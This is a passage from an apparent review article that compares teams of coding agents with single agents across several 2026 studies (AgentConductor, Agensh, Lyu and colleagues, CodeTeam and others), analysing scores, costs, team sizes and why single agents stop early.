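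RoleFlow also shows how much the model matters, since switching to a better one improved results slightly more than adding a team. On two sets of short Python problems, MBPP and HumanEval, GPT-4o-mini alone solved 83.7% and 88.3%. RoleFlow's team of GPT-4o-mini agents, which ran ten chains per problem and submitted the most promising program, solved 89.0% and 95.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5, answering each problem once with no team, solved 90.6% and 96.9%.

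Directing each worker's attention to one concern may still be useful in code review. A worker that looks only for security faults can use its whole context for them, and opposed personas like those in MoMoA may start a useful argument. However, a single agent could review the code three times with a different concern each time. To show that the role itself helps, an experiment would have to compare the specialists with the same number of general reviewers.

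### AgentConductor

ChatDev and MetaGPT use the same roles for every request, which wastes effort on easy problems. *AgentConductor* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained an orchestrator to choose the agents and their connections for each problem. The orchestrator is a small model with 3 billion parameters, and its workers run on GPT-4o-mini.

The orchestrator reads a programming problem, judges its difficulty and writes a plan in steps. Each step lists one or more agents from a fixed set of roles, including a planner, a searcher, a coder and a tester. The plan also states which earlier outputs each agent will read. Agents in the same step run at the same time, and the last step must include a tester, which runs the program. If the program fails, the orchestrator receives the error and a record of the first round, then writes a second and final plan, which may use different agents.

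For training, the orchestrator first imitated 4,500 example plans. It then practised by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and a numerical reward strengthens the better ones. A program that passes its tests earns 1.5, one that gives a wrong answer earns 1.0, and one that doesn't compile earns 0.6. The plan earns a separate reward for being sparse:

S = exp(e^(−V/N) + 2e^(−E/(V(V − 0.5))) + 1 − s/V)

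V is the number of agents in the plan, E is the number of connections between them and s is the number of steps. N is the maximum number of agents per round, which is 4 for an easy problem, 7 for a medium one and 10 for a hard one.

Suppose the plan for an easy problem starts with a planner and a searcher, followed by a coder that reads both their outputs and a tester that reads the coder's. This plan has four agents, three connections and three steps, so S is about 9.3. If the orchestrator adds a fifth agent, the plan exceeds the limit and the reward drops to about −0.24. The published formula adds this reward to the reward for the code. Unless the researchers rescaled the two, the shape of the plan therefore affected the total much more than whether the answer was right.

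The table shows the percentage of problems solved, with MetaGPT also running on GPT-4o-mini. The first three benchmarks consist of programming-contest problems.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini alone | MetaGPT | AgentConductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 20.3 | 51.3 | 58.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3 | 42.8 | 46.3 |
| CodeContests | 18.6 | 35.6 | 38.8 |
| HumanEval | 87.6 | 95.8 | 97.5 |
| MBPP | 73.5 | 92.3 | 95.1 |

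The abstract reports an improvement of up to 14.6% over the strongest alternative. This is the relative gain over MetaGPT on APPS, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. AgentConductor led the next-best system by just over 1 point on LiveCodeBench and CodeContests. It used fewer tokens on APPS than seven other systems that optimise their own structure, but that comparison leaves out MetaGPT.

AgentConductor's gains over GPT-4o-mini alone don't isolate the benefit of choosing good agents, since AgentConductor could also run its program and try again. GPT-4o-mini's own score is uncertain too. Ge and colleagues measured 83.7% on their selection of MBPP problems, 10 points higher than Wang and colleagues report.

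Most of the orchestrator's skill came from the reinforcement learning. Without it, the system solved only 29.8% of the APPS problems, and only 56.5% of its plans had the right format and respected the limit on agents. The training therefore taught the orchestrator to write usable plans as well as to choose suitable agents. A current frontier model would probably need less training on the format.

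Each of these problems calls for one short program, so the agents never have to divide it into modules or integrate separately written parts. AgentConductor is good evidence that the number of agents should depend on the problem. But its searchers and planners only help another agent write the code, and the results may not carry over to workers that build parts of a large program. RoleFlow's orchestrator could also revise its team, but it did so on only 11% of MBPP problems and 5% of HumanEval problems.

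### Roles that agents choose for themselves

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) argues against assigning roles in advance. The study covers about 25,000 runs, with 4 to 256 agents and eight models. In the most successful arrangement, the agents work one after another in a fixed order. Each reads everything the previous agents have written, then chooses its own role or decides not to contribute. In another arrangement, a coordinator assigns all the roles and the other agents work in parallel.

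With 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the fixed order scored 0.875 and the coordinator 0.767, on a scale from 0.25 to 1. The fixed order also scored higher with DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

Dochkina generated artificial business and planning problems, none of which required the agents to write working code. They included reviewing the security of an API, planning a company's move to a new security system and settling a conflict between a company's chief executive and its lawyers. Another language model scored the written answers for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practicality. A written plan can sound coherent even when two of its parts wouldn't work together, a fault that would make a program fail its tests.

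The comparison also changes two things at once. Agents in the fixed order choose their own roles, but they can also read finished work, which the coordinator's parallel workers can't. Dochkina attributes much of the advantage to seeing that work. Mediratta and colleagues found a similar benefit in coding when the second of two agents started from the first's finished work.

A smaller test in the same study better isolates the effect of role choice. With eight agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6, self-chosen roles scored 0.594 and fixed roles 0.574. With the weaker GLM-5, fixed roles did better, scoring 0.574 against 0.519. In a trial with GPT-4.1-mini, agents with complete freedom chose their roles simultaneously and scored 0.503, compared with 0.640 under a coordinator and 0.724 in the fixed order. They did worse because they often duplicated each other's roles.

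The study is therefore better evidence for letting workers see finished work than for removing roles. It is also weak evidence against using orchestrators in programming, where someone has to settle the APIs before parallel work starts.

### Which stage to delegate

The most thorough comparison of coding teams comes from Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*. They ran each main arrangement three times on all 200 ProgramBench tasks, in which agents must rebuild a program they can run but not read. They used three OpenAI models: the strong GPT-5.6 Sol, the mid-level Terra, and Luna, which costs about a twentieth as much per token as Sol.

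The orchestrator decides how many workers to start, up to five. Each worker sees only its own assignment, not the full task or the other workers' conversations. Minimal guidance covers how to delegate and the need to avoid conflicts between workers' tasks, but leaves the orchestrator to choose what to delegate and when. Stage guidance divides the work into planning, implementation and verification and specifies which stages to delegate. Planning workers investigate without editing files. Implementation workers receive a list of the files they own, the interfaces they must preserve and the tests they should run. Verification workers look for faults and report how to reproduce them, but leave the repairs to the orchestrator.

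The single agent also worked either with minimal guidance or with instructions to go through all three stages. In the table, Sol is always the single agent or the orchestrator, and the orchestrator waits for its workers. The first number is the mean score out of 100 on the hidden tests, and the second is the cost per task.

| Arrangement | Sol workers | Luna workers |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, minimal guidance | 52.1 for $0.24 | – |
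| Single agent, three-stage guidance | 57.7 for $0.38 | – |
| Team, minimal guidance | 61.8 for $1.28 | 57.5 for $0.31 |
| Team, delegating only planning | 63.4 for $1.12 | 60.1 for $0.40 |
| Team, delegating only implementation | 59.6 for $0.78 | 56.4 for $0.43 |
| Team, delegating only verification | 60.0 for $1.07 | 58.7 for $0.44 |
| Team, delegating all three stages | 63.1 for $2.29 | 56.9 for $0.52 |

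Every team of Sol agents beat the single agent given the same guidance. Teams that had minimal guidance or delegated all three stages cost roughly four to seven times as much as that agent. The team that delegated only planning cost about three times as much. It scored as well as the team that delegated all three stages and cost half as much.

#### Points per dollar

To compare arrangements with different costs, Samway and colleagues define the efficiency of a team c as

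η = (R_c − R_solo) / (C_c − C_solo)

R_c and C_c are the team's score and total cost, and R_solo and C_solo are those of the single agent with the same guidance. The result is the number of points gained per additional dollar.

The Sol team that delegated planning scored 63.4, which is 5.7 points above the baseline of 57.7. It cost $1.12 per task instead of $0.38, or $148 more over all 200 tasks. That is a gain of about 3.8 points per extra $100. No other stage exceeded 2.4 points per $100, and delegating all three achieved 1.4.

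By the same calculation, money is better spent first on good instructions than on a team of Sol workers. The three-stage guidance raised the single agent's score by 5.6 points for an extra $0.14 per task, or about 20 points per $100. Comparing a guided team with an unguided single agent would make this gain look like an effect of the team.

Points gained per extra dollar is an unreliable measure when the extra cost is close to zero. Samway and colleagues report 51 points per $100 for Luna planners, 13 times the figure for Sol planners. But the Luna planners added only about two cents to the cost of a task, so a one-cent difference would change the result greatly. When the orchestrator kept working instead of waiting, Luna planners added twelve cents and gained about 12 points per $100. They still look like good value, but their advantage over Sol planners is closer to three times than thirteen.

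#### Why planning paid off

Planning in this experiment mostly meant finding out what the original program does. Each worker ran the program with different inputs and reported how it behaved, and the orchestrator then wrote the code. The workers' expertise came from the information they had gathered. Separate contexts suited this job well because an orchestrator can use ten reports on ten features without fitting ten pieces of code together.

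The team that delegated everything started about as many workers before coding began as the planning team did. It then delegated about as much again during implementation and verification, but the extra delegation brought no benefit.

Cheap models were good enough for gathering information. The single agent scored 57.7. In the runs where the orchestrator didn't wait, a Sol orchestrator scored 60.5 with Luna planners and 63.6 with Sol planners. The cheaper Luna planners thus achieved 47.5% of the Sol planners' gain over the single agent, for 13.9% of the added cost. Luna workers that wrote code lowered the score to 56.4, below the single agent's. Faulty code becomes part of the program, while a mistaken report may do no harm if the orchestrator checks it.

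The orchestrator's model mattered more than the workers'. With Luna planners throughout, the team scored 42.5 under a Luna orchestrator, 51.6 under Terra and 60.5 under Sol. The team led by Terra still scored 6 points less than Sol working alone. These results agree with Liu's finding that a strong manager helps a weak worker, although here the strong model also wrote the code.

#### Orchestrators that don't wait

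An orchestrator that continues while its workers run should finish sooner, and with minimal guidance it did. The Sol team took 2.6 minutes instead of 6.5, but its score fell from 61.8 to 55.9. In the runs that the researchers inspected, the orchestrator often acted on partial results or ended the task before its workers had finished.

The three-stage instructions tell the orchestrator to collect every report before moving on, which removed the difference in score between waiting for each worker and not waiting. The team that delegated all three stages scored 63.2 in 7.6 minutes without waiting and 63.1 in 9.5 minutes with waiting. The single agent with the same guidance took 2.5 minutes, about a third of the faster team's time.

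Letting agents message each other while they worked didn't help. Sol teams' scores didn't change, and Luna teams' scores fell by 4 to 7 points. Workers mostly sent progress reports to the orchestrator, which would receive their results anyway. About half of Luna's messages failed, usually because the worker filled in the recipient incorrectly or addressed an agent that didn't exist.

#### Where the pattern changes

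The result reversed on Commit0's 16-library subset, where implementation was the best single stage to delegate in eight of ten settings and planning was never clearly the best. Commit0 supplies the file layout, the stubs and the unit tests, so planners have little to discover, while implementers can fill in many independent functions at once. This explanation is more convincing than the measurements, because each arrangement had only one run and Sol already achieved a perfect score on 12 of the 16 libraries.

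The reversal suggests that an orchestrator should use extra workers where the task has the most work that can be done separately. That may be investigation if the program is unfamiliar, or writing the modules if it has a complete contract and good tests.

Other models didn't always benefit from a team. Claude Haiku 4.5 delegated readily, but its teams scored no better than Haiku alone and cost about twice as much. Claude Opus 4.7 with minimal guidance started only 0.3 workers per task, so it usually worked alone, and it gained nothing. When instructed to delegate all three stages, it gained 4 to 6 points. On a sample of 30 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 5.9 points from a team at 2.3 times the cost. Evidently, an orchestrator has to delegate and be able to use the workers' results.

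When working alone, the GPT-5.6 models usually wrote the whole program as one Python file. This may also have favoured planning, because a single file leaves implementers little to divide. The gains from teams were also generally largest on the easiest tasks, which fits poorly with the idea that teams are mainly for hard problems.

### How many workers

When the orchestrator chose its team size, raising the limit from five workers to twenty didn't clearly improve the score, and the cost rose in most settings. Samway and colleagues then set the number themselves, giving a Sol orchestrator 2, 4, 8 or 16 Luna workers.

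Each increase in the number of planners raised the score slightly, for a total gain of 2.2 points from two planners to sixteen. Scores for teams of implementers and teams of verifiers rose from two workers to four, then fell by 1.5 and 1.1 points respectively from four to sixteen, though drops that small could be due to chance. Each team size had only one run.

The records of these runs help explain the difference. Each planner ran the original program about seven times, however many planners there were, so sixteen planners brought back far more information than two. Implementers ran it only about once each. As the number of implementers grew, the orchestrator cut the same plan into smaller pieces, and the average assignment shrank from 1,400 characters to 400. Luna's share of the code edits rose from 54% to 85%. The orchestrator's final check used five or six runs of the original program,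 whether it was combining two modules or sixteen. Implementers almost never wrote to the same file, so overlapping edits weren't the problem.

Extra planners therefore added information, while extra implementers mostly split the existing work into smaller pieces and moved it to a weaker model. The experiment doesn't show that sixteen Sol implementers would also plateau.

According to the abstract, sixteen Luna planners came within 1.4 points of a strong team at 70% lower cost. The 70% figure holds only against the Sol team that delegated all three stages, which cost $2.55 per task. The Sol team that delegated only planning was just as good and cost $1.24 per task, so the saving against that team is closer to 40%.

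The right number of workers also depends on the task. Xue and colleagues found no loss of quality when their orchestrator chose a single worker for more than a third of its tasks.

#### Agensh, with up to 1,024 agents

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, increased team size much further by removing the orchestrator. All the agents receive the same prompt, apart from their names. Each one reads the current state of the project, announces which part it will work on, writes and tests that part, merges it and looks for more work. The agents share a Git repository, a chat system and a board of short notes that record confirmed facts, failed approaches, claimed tasks and completed changes. If two agents claim the same work, they settle it by direct message.

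The researchers tested Agensh on the five hardest ProgramBench tasks, which include FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. All agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol at a high reasoning setting, with a six-hour limit. A single agent tends to stop early, so the harness prompted it to continue whenever it tried to stop.

| Number of agents | Tests passed, mean of five tasks | Tests passed, pandoc only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.31% | 33.89% |
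| 8 | 20.68% | – |
| 32 | 26.52% | – |
| 128 | 28.78% | 50.94% |
| 1,024 | not tested | 55.06% |

Eight agents were barely better than one, and most of the improvement came between 8 and 32. Zhan and colleagues tried 1,024 agents only on pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. There, each doubling of the team added an average of 2.4 points up to 128 agents and 1.4 points from 128 to 1,024.

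Larger teams also made faster progress. On pandoc, 128 agents passed 30% of the tests at the half-hour check, 32 agents after an hour and 8 agents after an hour and a half. The single agent hadn't reached 30% after two hours. The harness started only one agent every 30 seconds during the first hour, so about 60 of the 128 were running at the half-hour check.

Zhan and colleagues give no costs, but the starting schedule allows a rough estimate of the agents' total running time. The 1,024 agents had about 4,800 hours in total, the 128 agents about 700, and the single agent 6. The last 4 points on pandoc therefore took about 4,100 extra hours, nearly six times the 128-agent team's total. That might be worthwhile for someone with a deadline and a very large budget.

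The agents also developed specialities that nobody had assigned. When eight agents worked on the molecular simulation program gromacs, some announced a module interface and others wrote commands that followed it. With 128, agents began choosing reviewers with relevant experience. With 1,024, several acted mainly as integrators, and an agent with finished code could contact a few of them and hand it to the first that accepted. The agents had the same models, tools and instructions, so their expertise came from the information in their contexts. But the researchers describe selected episodes and didn't test what happens without the specialities, so the roles may have resulted from having many agents rather than caused the higher scores.

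The study reports no repeated runs and uses only one model. The researchers also didn't run an orchestrated team of the same size, so their argument that a central orchestrator would limit such a team is untested.

Agensh kept improving well beyond four workers, where Samway and colleagues' implementers plateaued. This is probably partly because every Agensh agent investigates the original program as well as writing code, so each new agent can bring new information, as the extra planners did. Agensh also used the strong model throughout, spread the integration among many agents and had six hours for programs with hundreds or thousands of features to discover. Even with 128 agents, it failed 71% of the tests on average.

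## Whether a team does better than one agent

In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, a team of 128 agents passed more tests than a single agent, but the team ran for a combined total of roughly 700 hours and the single agent ran for 6. Whether the team did better depends on what is held equal in the comparison, such as total running time.

### Three meanings of "better"

The final score is the share of hidden tests a program passes when the run ends. The score at equal time is the share each program passes after the same number of minutes. The score at equal cost is the share each passes when both arrangements have spent the same amount, counting every agent's tokens.

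In the same set of runs, a team can score higher than a single agent at the end and after equal time, but lower at equal cost. Lyu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol build 30 Python libraries from NL2Repo, both alone and as an orchestrator whose workers ran on the same model. They scored snapshots of the code taken every five minutes.

| Share of hidden tests passed | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
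| After 5 minutes | 16.9% | 47.2% |
| After 20 minutes | 64.6% | 70.1% |
| At the end of the run | 67.7% | 70.6% |
| After spending $2 | 61.7% | 17.8% |
| After spending $3 | 67.1% | 31.5% |

The team was ahead throughout and finished in 19 minutes on average, compared with 27 for the single agent. But after spending $3, the single agent had nearly reached its final score, while the team was less than halfway to its own. A full run cost $11.56 on average for the team and $3.02 for the single agent.

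The equal-cost comparison is limited because the single agent stops when it judges the work complete, even if it has money left. With a budget of $12 per library, the team's 70.6% is the better result unless the single agent can make use of its unspent $9. A fair test at that budget has to keep the single agent working, which Lyu and colleagues tried in other experiments.

### Small gains on random tasks

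For their main comparison, Lyu and colleagues drew 30 tasks at random from NL2Repo and 30 from ProgramBench, ten from each level of difficulty. The single agent and the team both ran in Codex. The team's prompt had one extra sentence allowing the orchestrator to delegate when useful. The orchestrator could run up to 20 workers at once and decided how many to start and what to ask of them. A run ended when the agent declared the task complete, or after four hours. The orchestrator delegated in every GPT-5.6 Sol run, typically to between seven and ten workers.

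The researchers repeated the ProgramBench runs with two later models of the same family.

| Model, on ProgramBench | Final score, single agent → team | Minutes, single agent → team | Cost, single agent → team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2 → 77.4 | 39 → 40 | $5.69 → $18.32 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.5 → 71.0 | 18 → 24 | $1.77 → $5.52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5 → 84.2 | 61 → 52 | $5.50 → $14.30 |

The costs are calculated at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices for all three models, so differences in cost reflect differences in token use. With the NL2Repo result included, teams scored about 1 to 5 points higher than a single agent and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much.

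These gains are small compared with the variation between runs. Two runs of the same arrangement on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, and on 10 of the 30 tasks the lead switched between the team and the single agent when the researchers repeated the comparison. More than half of the gain with GPT-6.1 Sol came from one task, hush, on which the single agent scored 13.0% and the team 87.7%. Still, the team probably has a small advantage, since it scored higher overall with all three models and, over two rounds of runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, scored higher on 22 of the 30 tasks.

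The small gain from Lyu and colleagues' GPT-5.6 Sol teams depended on how much the single agent had left uninvestigated, because the extra money mostly paid for investigation. In the second round of ProgramBench runs, only 2 of 331 workers wrote any part of the finished program. The others mostly ran the original program and reported what it did, and the orchestrator wrote the code, much as in Samway and colleagues' planning teams. The teams therefore had little code to coordinate, although Lyu and colleagues say such a small gain would be expected from the coordination overhead that Brooks described in human teams.

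The benchmark also affected how early the team pulled ahead. NL2Repo's tests check each module separately, so modules that workers write in parallel start passing within minutes. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, and none can pass until the file that connects the modules exists. In the median run, the orchestrator wrote that file after 11.6 minutes and the single agent after 9.0.

A smaller replication used Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, with ten tasks per benchmark and one run per task. On ProgramBench the team averaged 95.5 and the single agent 90.7, but the team cost 3.1 times as much. Nearly all of the improvement came from three hard tasks, where the team gained 12.6 to 18.6 points. On six of the other tasks the orchestrator started at most two workers and the team scored within 2 points of the single agent, so Opus 5.5 delegated mainly where delegation helped. On NL2Repo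 the team scored lower, 90.5 compared with 94.4, because on one task it left out helper functions that the hidden tests import. The other nine tasks showed no real difference.

### Stopping too early

On ProgramBench, the median gain from using a team was larger on the hard tasks than on the easy and medium ones with all three GPT models. To find out why, Lyu and colleagues looked at how the single agent finished on 16 of the benchmark's 18 hard tasks. They read the end of 17 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, and in every one the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed.

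Some of these checks were very narrow. On skeema, a database tool, the single agent never connected its program to a working database. On gittype, a typing game, it captured error messages and ordinary output together when comparing its program with the original, so it didn't notice that its program was sending some messages to the wrong place. That mistake alone accounted for between 56 and 75 of the hidden tests that a single-agent run failed and both team runs passed.

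If the team's advantage came from extra checking, a single agent that checks more should also improve. To test this, the researchers added a short passage to the prompt in which they told the agent to run the original program across its whole public interface before writing any code, record the outputs, and check every recorded behaviour before finishing.

The clearest example is atlas, a tool for managing database schemas. The table gives the average share of hidden tests passed and the average cost of a run.

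| Model, on atlas | Single agent | Single agent with the added instruction | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47% for $2.20 | 75% for $3.80 | 77% for $31.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 70% for $3.50 | 73% for $1.60 | 79% for $9.70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88% for $4.70 | 88% for $5.00 | 90% for $11.70 |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction to investigate first added 28 points for $1.60, and the team added only 2 more for another $27. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the single agent reached 88% without the instruction, and workers added 2 points. Opus 5.5 behaved similarly on this task. It stopped after an hour at 81.7%, but reached 91.1% when the researchers made it continue for four hours and 91.5% when they told it to investigate first.

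Over all 16 hard tasks, the effect was weaker.

| Model, on 16 hard tasks | Single agent's score | Gain from a team | Gain from the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4 | +8.8, at 3.75 times the cost | +6.7, at 1.5 times the cost |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5 | +6.0, at 3.9 times the cost | +0.8, at about the same cost |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5 | +2.8, at 2.8 times the cost | −1.5, at slightly lower cost |

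Lyu and colleagues conclude that the instruction recovers most of the team's gain with GPT-5.6 Sol, which is true on average, but the instruction's benefit varied widely between tasks. Five tasks, including atlas, gained between 12 and 28 points from the instruction, and no other task gained more than 8. On the median task, the instruction added 1.3 points and the team added 4.9. The instruction is easy enough to try first, but on many tasks it would leave most of the team's gain unrecovered.

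The amount of checking also predicts the scores less well than this explanation suggests. The researchers counted the commands that ran the original and the new program on the same input. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the median was 19 for the single agent and 56 for the team, yet the team scored only 2.8 points higher. With the added instruction, the single agent made only 10 such comparisons, and its score fell by only 1.5 points. Scores probably depend less on how often an agent checks than on which features it checks, which the count doesn't measure.

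The instruction did not help in some other settings. In DeepSeek's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on atlas stayed at about 50%. NL2Repo has no original program to run, so on four of its hard tasks the researchers told the agent to check every example in the specification instead. The agent's score fell by 13 to 47 points on all four. On three of them, a team beat a single agent without the instruction by 6 to 10 points.

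A further trial on NL2Repo supports the broader idea that the single agent lacked feedback, though it covered only one library, sqlparse, which is little evidence. Without visible tests, the single agent had passed 71.5% on average and the team 82.0%. The researchers then let the agents run 93 of the 461 hidden tests as they worked, and scored them on the other 368. The single agent passed 86.7% and two teams passed 86.1% and 87.0%, so the better feedback removed the team's advantage.

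### Runs that couldn't stop early

Lyu and colleagues ran much longer experiments on three hard ProgramBench tasks to see how much of the team's advantage remains when a single agent keeps working. Whenever an agent stopped, the harness sent it a message with the time left and a request to continue. The single agent had up to 20 hours. The team usually had 4 because it cost several times as much per hour. Its orchestrator had instructions to use many workers and give each its own module. The table gives the results with GPT-5.6 Sol.

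| Task | Single agent | Team | Scores at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| delta (displays differences between files) | 75.2% after 20 hours, $260 | 91.5% after 8.5 hours, $1,201 | Team ahead, 84.0% to 75.2% at $260 |
| lightningcss (processes and compresses web style sheets) | 77.1% after 18.2 hours, $435 | 77.7% after 4 hours, $269 | Team ahead, 77.7% to 75.8% at $269 |
| solar (compiles the language Solidity) | 66.4% after 8.4 hours, $128 | 46.0% after 4 hours, $73 | Single agent ahead, 56.4% to 45.7% at $48 |

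On delta, the single agent led until each side had spent about $100, and the team was ahead from about $150. So a team can win at equal cost, but here it did so only after spending far more than a single agent normally would. The lead on lightningcss is no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

With GPT-6.1 Sol, the team again beat the single agent on delta at equal cost, by 10.3 points, and again lost on solar, by 6.7 points. At equal time, though, the team led on solar, with 85.4% after four hours to the single agent's 73.0%. The single agent took 20 hours to spend the $181 that the team spent in four.

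#### Starting again with an empty context

The single agent on delta made almost no progress in the second half of its run. Its program passed 706 of 949 tests after 10.5 hours and 714 after 20. By the sixth hour, the program exactly reproduced all 34 examples supplied with the task. The agent then began inventing test cases. In the last six hours, most of its repairs fixed differences on those cases, and it hardly touched whole features that were still failing.

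A worker starts with an empty context, so it doesn't inherit this kind of preoccupation. Lyu and colleagues tested whether an empty context also helps a single agent. They took the single agent's code after 8 to 12 hours and continued it in two ways. In one, the agent resumed its old conversation, which Codex shortens automatically when it grows too long. In the other, they cleared the context every three hours and left the agent only the files.

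In all six cases, covering three tasks and two models, agents progressed faster in the first hour with a cleared context than when they resumed their conversation. The lead was under a point with GPT-5.6 Sol, and in five of the six cases the two approaches ended with similar results. The exception was the delta task with GPT-6.1 Sol. The agent that resumed its conversation spent 52 of its next 55 comparisons on syntax highlighting, which concerned only one of its 173 failing tests, and gained nothing in that hour. In the same time, two agents with empty contexts read the manual, compared 37 and 22 different features, and passed 19 and 48 more tests.

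The researchers also gave the old code to a new team. The team improved it sooner than the single agent with cleared contexts did, but not by more for the same cost. Part of a team's benefit on a long task therefore seems to come from starting with a fresh context, which a single agent can also be given at no cost.

#### Code in modules

Clearing the context didn't explain the result on delta with GPT-5.6 Sol. Whichever way the single agent continued, it stayed between 5.5 and 8.7 points behind the team at equal cost. The single agent had written all 7,728 lines of its program in one file, while the team's program had 22 files, none with more than 12% of the code. The original program has 76 files.

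Lyu and colleagues suggest that modular code explains the remaining gap, but they observed this difference without testing its effect. The evidence is mixed. On lightningcss, GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote a single file when working alone and ended level with the team. Across 20 tasks in which agents stopped when they chose, the team's advantage had almost no correlation (0.10) with how many more files it wrote.

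The team on delta also checked more of the program. Within an hour it had compared 74 of the program's 85 features with the original, while the single agent had compared 31. The single agent first looked at merge conflicts after about an hour and a half, mostly using example files that contained one ordinary conflict. It passed 5 of the 20 hidden tests on that feature, and the team passed 18. Giving each worker a module may have helped mainly because each feature then had an agent responsible for checking it.

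The team's instructions also told it to divide the program into modules and test each one. When the researchers gave a single agent the same instructions but no workers, its average on delta after four hours rose from 54.1% to 57.6%. The team's average was 67.9%, so the instructions accounted for at most about a quarter of the team's advantage.

#### Edits that broke coupled code

On solar, the team's score fell after the first hour. The orchestrator was working alone by then, and it added two checks to code that every input passes through. One was the check described earlier, which rejected import lines, and the other rejected valid programs for a different reason. The orchestrator tested both changes on stored examples, which were all one-line programs with empty function bodies, and found no problem.

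At the end, the single agent passed 434 tests that the team did not. The team had passed 138 of these earlier and then broken them, and had never passed the other 296. Two further team runs broke fewer passing tests but still ended at 54% and 57%, below the single agent. Breaking passing tests therefore worsened the team's result but did not cause most of the shortfall.

The mistakes were easy to find once the inputs changed. The researchers gave the damaged code to four new sessions, two with a single agent and two with a team. All four wrote multi-line programs, ran into the first faulty check within 38 minutes and fixed it.

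In the long runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, teams permanently lost about 14 passing tests per hour, compared with about 1.4 for single agents. Two of the 30 team runs ended with a program that didn't build, while none of the 38 single-agent runs did. Workers weren't the main source of the damage, since only 6 of the 15 breakages that the researchers traced to shared code in team runs involved editing or calling a worker's code.

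### The same computation for both

The fairest way to isolate the benefit of teamwork is to give a single agent as much computation as the team. *CodeTeam* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes such a comparison. Four "architect" agents draft competing designs, and a "chief technical officer" picks one and turns it into a contract that software can check. Other agents write the files, and a tester sends failures back for repair. Every agent runs on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model.

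On the 104 NL2Repo tasks, CodeTeam passed 48.2% of the tests, compared with 33.3% for a single agent that wrote each library in one pass. But CodeTeam also used about 37 times as much computing time. When a single agent had about the same computing time, it passed 45.80% and CodeTeam passed 48.25%, so the gap fell from about 15 points to about 2.5. Wang and colleagues report no significance test for the remaining difference.

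None of the seven systems Wang and colleagues tested produced a library that passed all its tests in any of 520 attempts. CodeTeam came closest, with 16 attempts that passed more than 90% of the tests and a best of 96.9%. These percentages can't be compared directly with those of Lyu and colleagues, who count up to 1,014 tests for one NL2Repo library, while Wang and colleagues count at most 80.

CodeTeam was also tested on 24 of the tasks with parts removed one at a time. Without the tester and the repairs, the pass rate fell by 7.2 points. Always using four coding agents, instead of letting the architects choose the number, changed the pass rate by only 0.05 points. Testing seems to have mattered much more than how the system divided the work among agents, and a single agent can also run tests.

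*DrugCoding* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared single-agent and team versions of one system on seven models. The task was to choose tools for drug research and pass them the right inputs, such as the text codes that describe molecules. A session counted as correct only if every tool and input matched the reference answer.

| Model | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.16% | 98.40% |
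| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 95.76% | 97.36% |
| Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B | 96.88% | 97.76% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 96.96% | 95.36% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 97.60% | 96.32% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 96.64% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.36% | 99.60% |

The team did better with four models and worse with three. Its average across all models was 0.56 points higher, but without GPT-5.6 Sol, the single agent averaged 97.6% and the team 97.2%.

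The three models that scored lowest alone also gained most from a team. Teams may make up for a model's weaknesses, but the pattern could also be due to chance. If scores vary randomly between runs, a model that happened to do badly alone would tend to do better the next time, with or without a team. This is only weak evidence about software teams, because Hu and colleagues didn't score whole programs or compare costs, and most of the single-agent scores left little room for improvement.

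### Whether teams help more on easy or hard tasks

Lyu and colleagues found that teams gained more on the hard ProgramBench tasks, while Samway and colleagues found the largest gains on the easy ones. The contradiction depends partly on which model and which average one looks at. Both groups used GPT-5.6 Sol. Among Lyu and colleagues' random tasks, the median gain with that model was 2.0 points on hard tasks and 1.7 on the rest. The difference was clear with the later models, which Samway and colleagues didn't test. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the median gain was 8.4 points on hard tasks and 1.0 on the rest.

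Reasoning effort differed much more. Samway and colleagues set their models to medium effort in a minimal harness of their own, and Lyu and colleagues used Codex at a very high setting. In both studies the agent decided when to stop. Samway and colleagues' single agent took about 20 actions and cost $0.24 to $0.38 per task, whereas Lyu and colleagues' worked for 39 minutes and cost $5.69 at the same token prices.

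A single agent that works for a few minutes will probably leave plenty undone, even on an easy program, that a team's workers can find. After 39 minutes, the same model has nearly finished many easy programs. Lyu and colleagues' single agent scored 98.4% on the utility hex, for example, so a team could add at most 1.6 points. Only the harder tasks left room for a large gain.

This suggests that a team helps most when a single agent stops with a lot of reachable work left. The results on Lyu and colleagues' hard tasks mostly fit that pattern. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the five largest gains came on programs where the single agent scored between 47% and 76%. The team gained only 3.2 points on FFmpeg, where the single agent scored 7%, and 2.6 on jsonschema, where it scored 92%. Exceptions include solar, where the single agent scored 51% and the team did worse.

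Nobody has tested this explanation directly. One test would be to rerun Samway and colleagues' teams at higher reasoning effort. If the explanation is right, the largest gains should move from the easy tasks to the harder ones.

Whether CodeTeam's lead is larger on harder tasks depends on the baseline. Its lead over the one-pass single agent was 15.6 points on hard NL2Repo tasks and 12.8 on easy ones. Its lead over CodeS, an earlier system that sketches a library in stages before writing it, was 4.6 points on hard tasks and 5.2 on easy ones.

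### Better models and larger tasks

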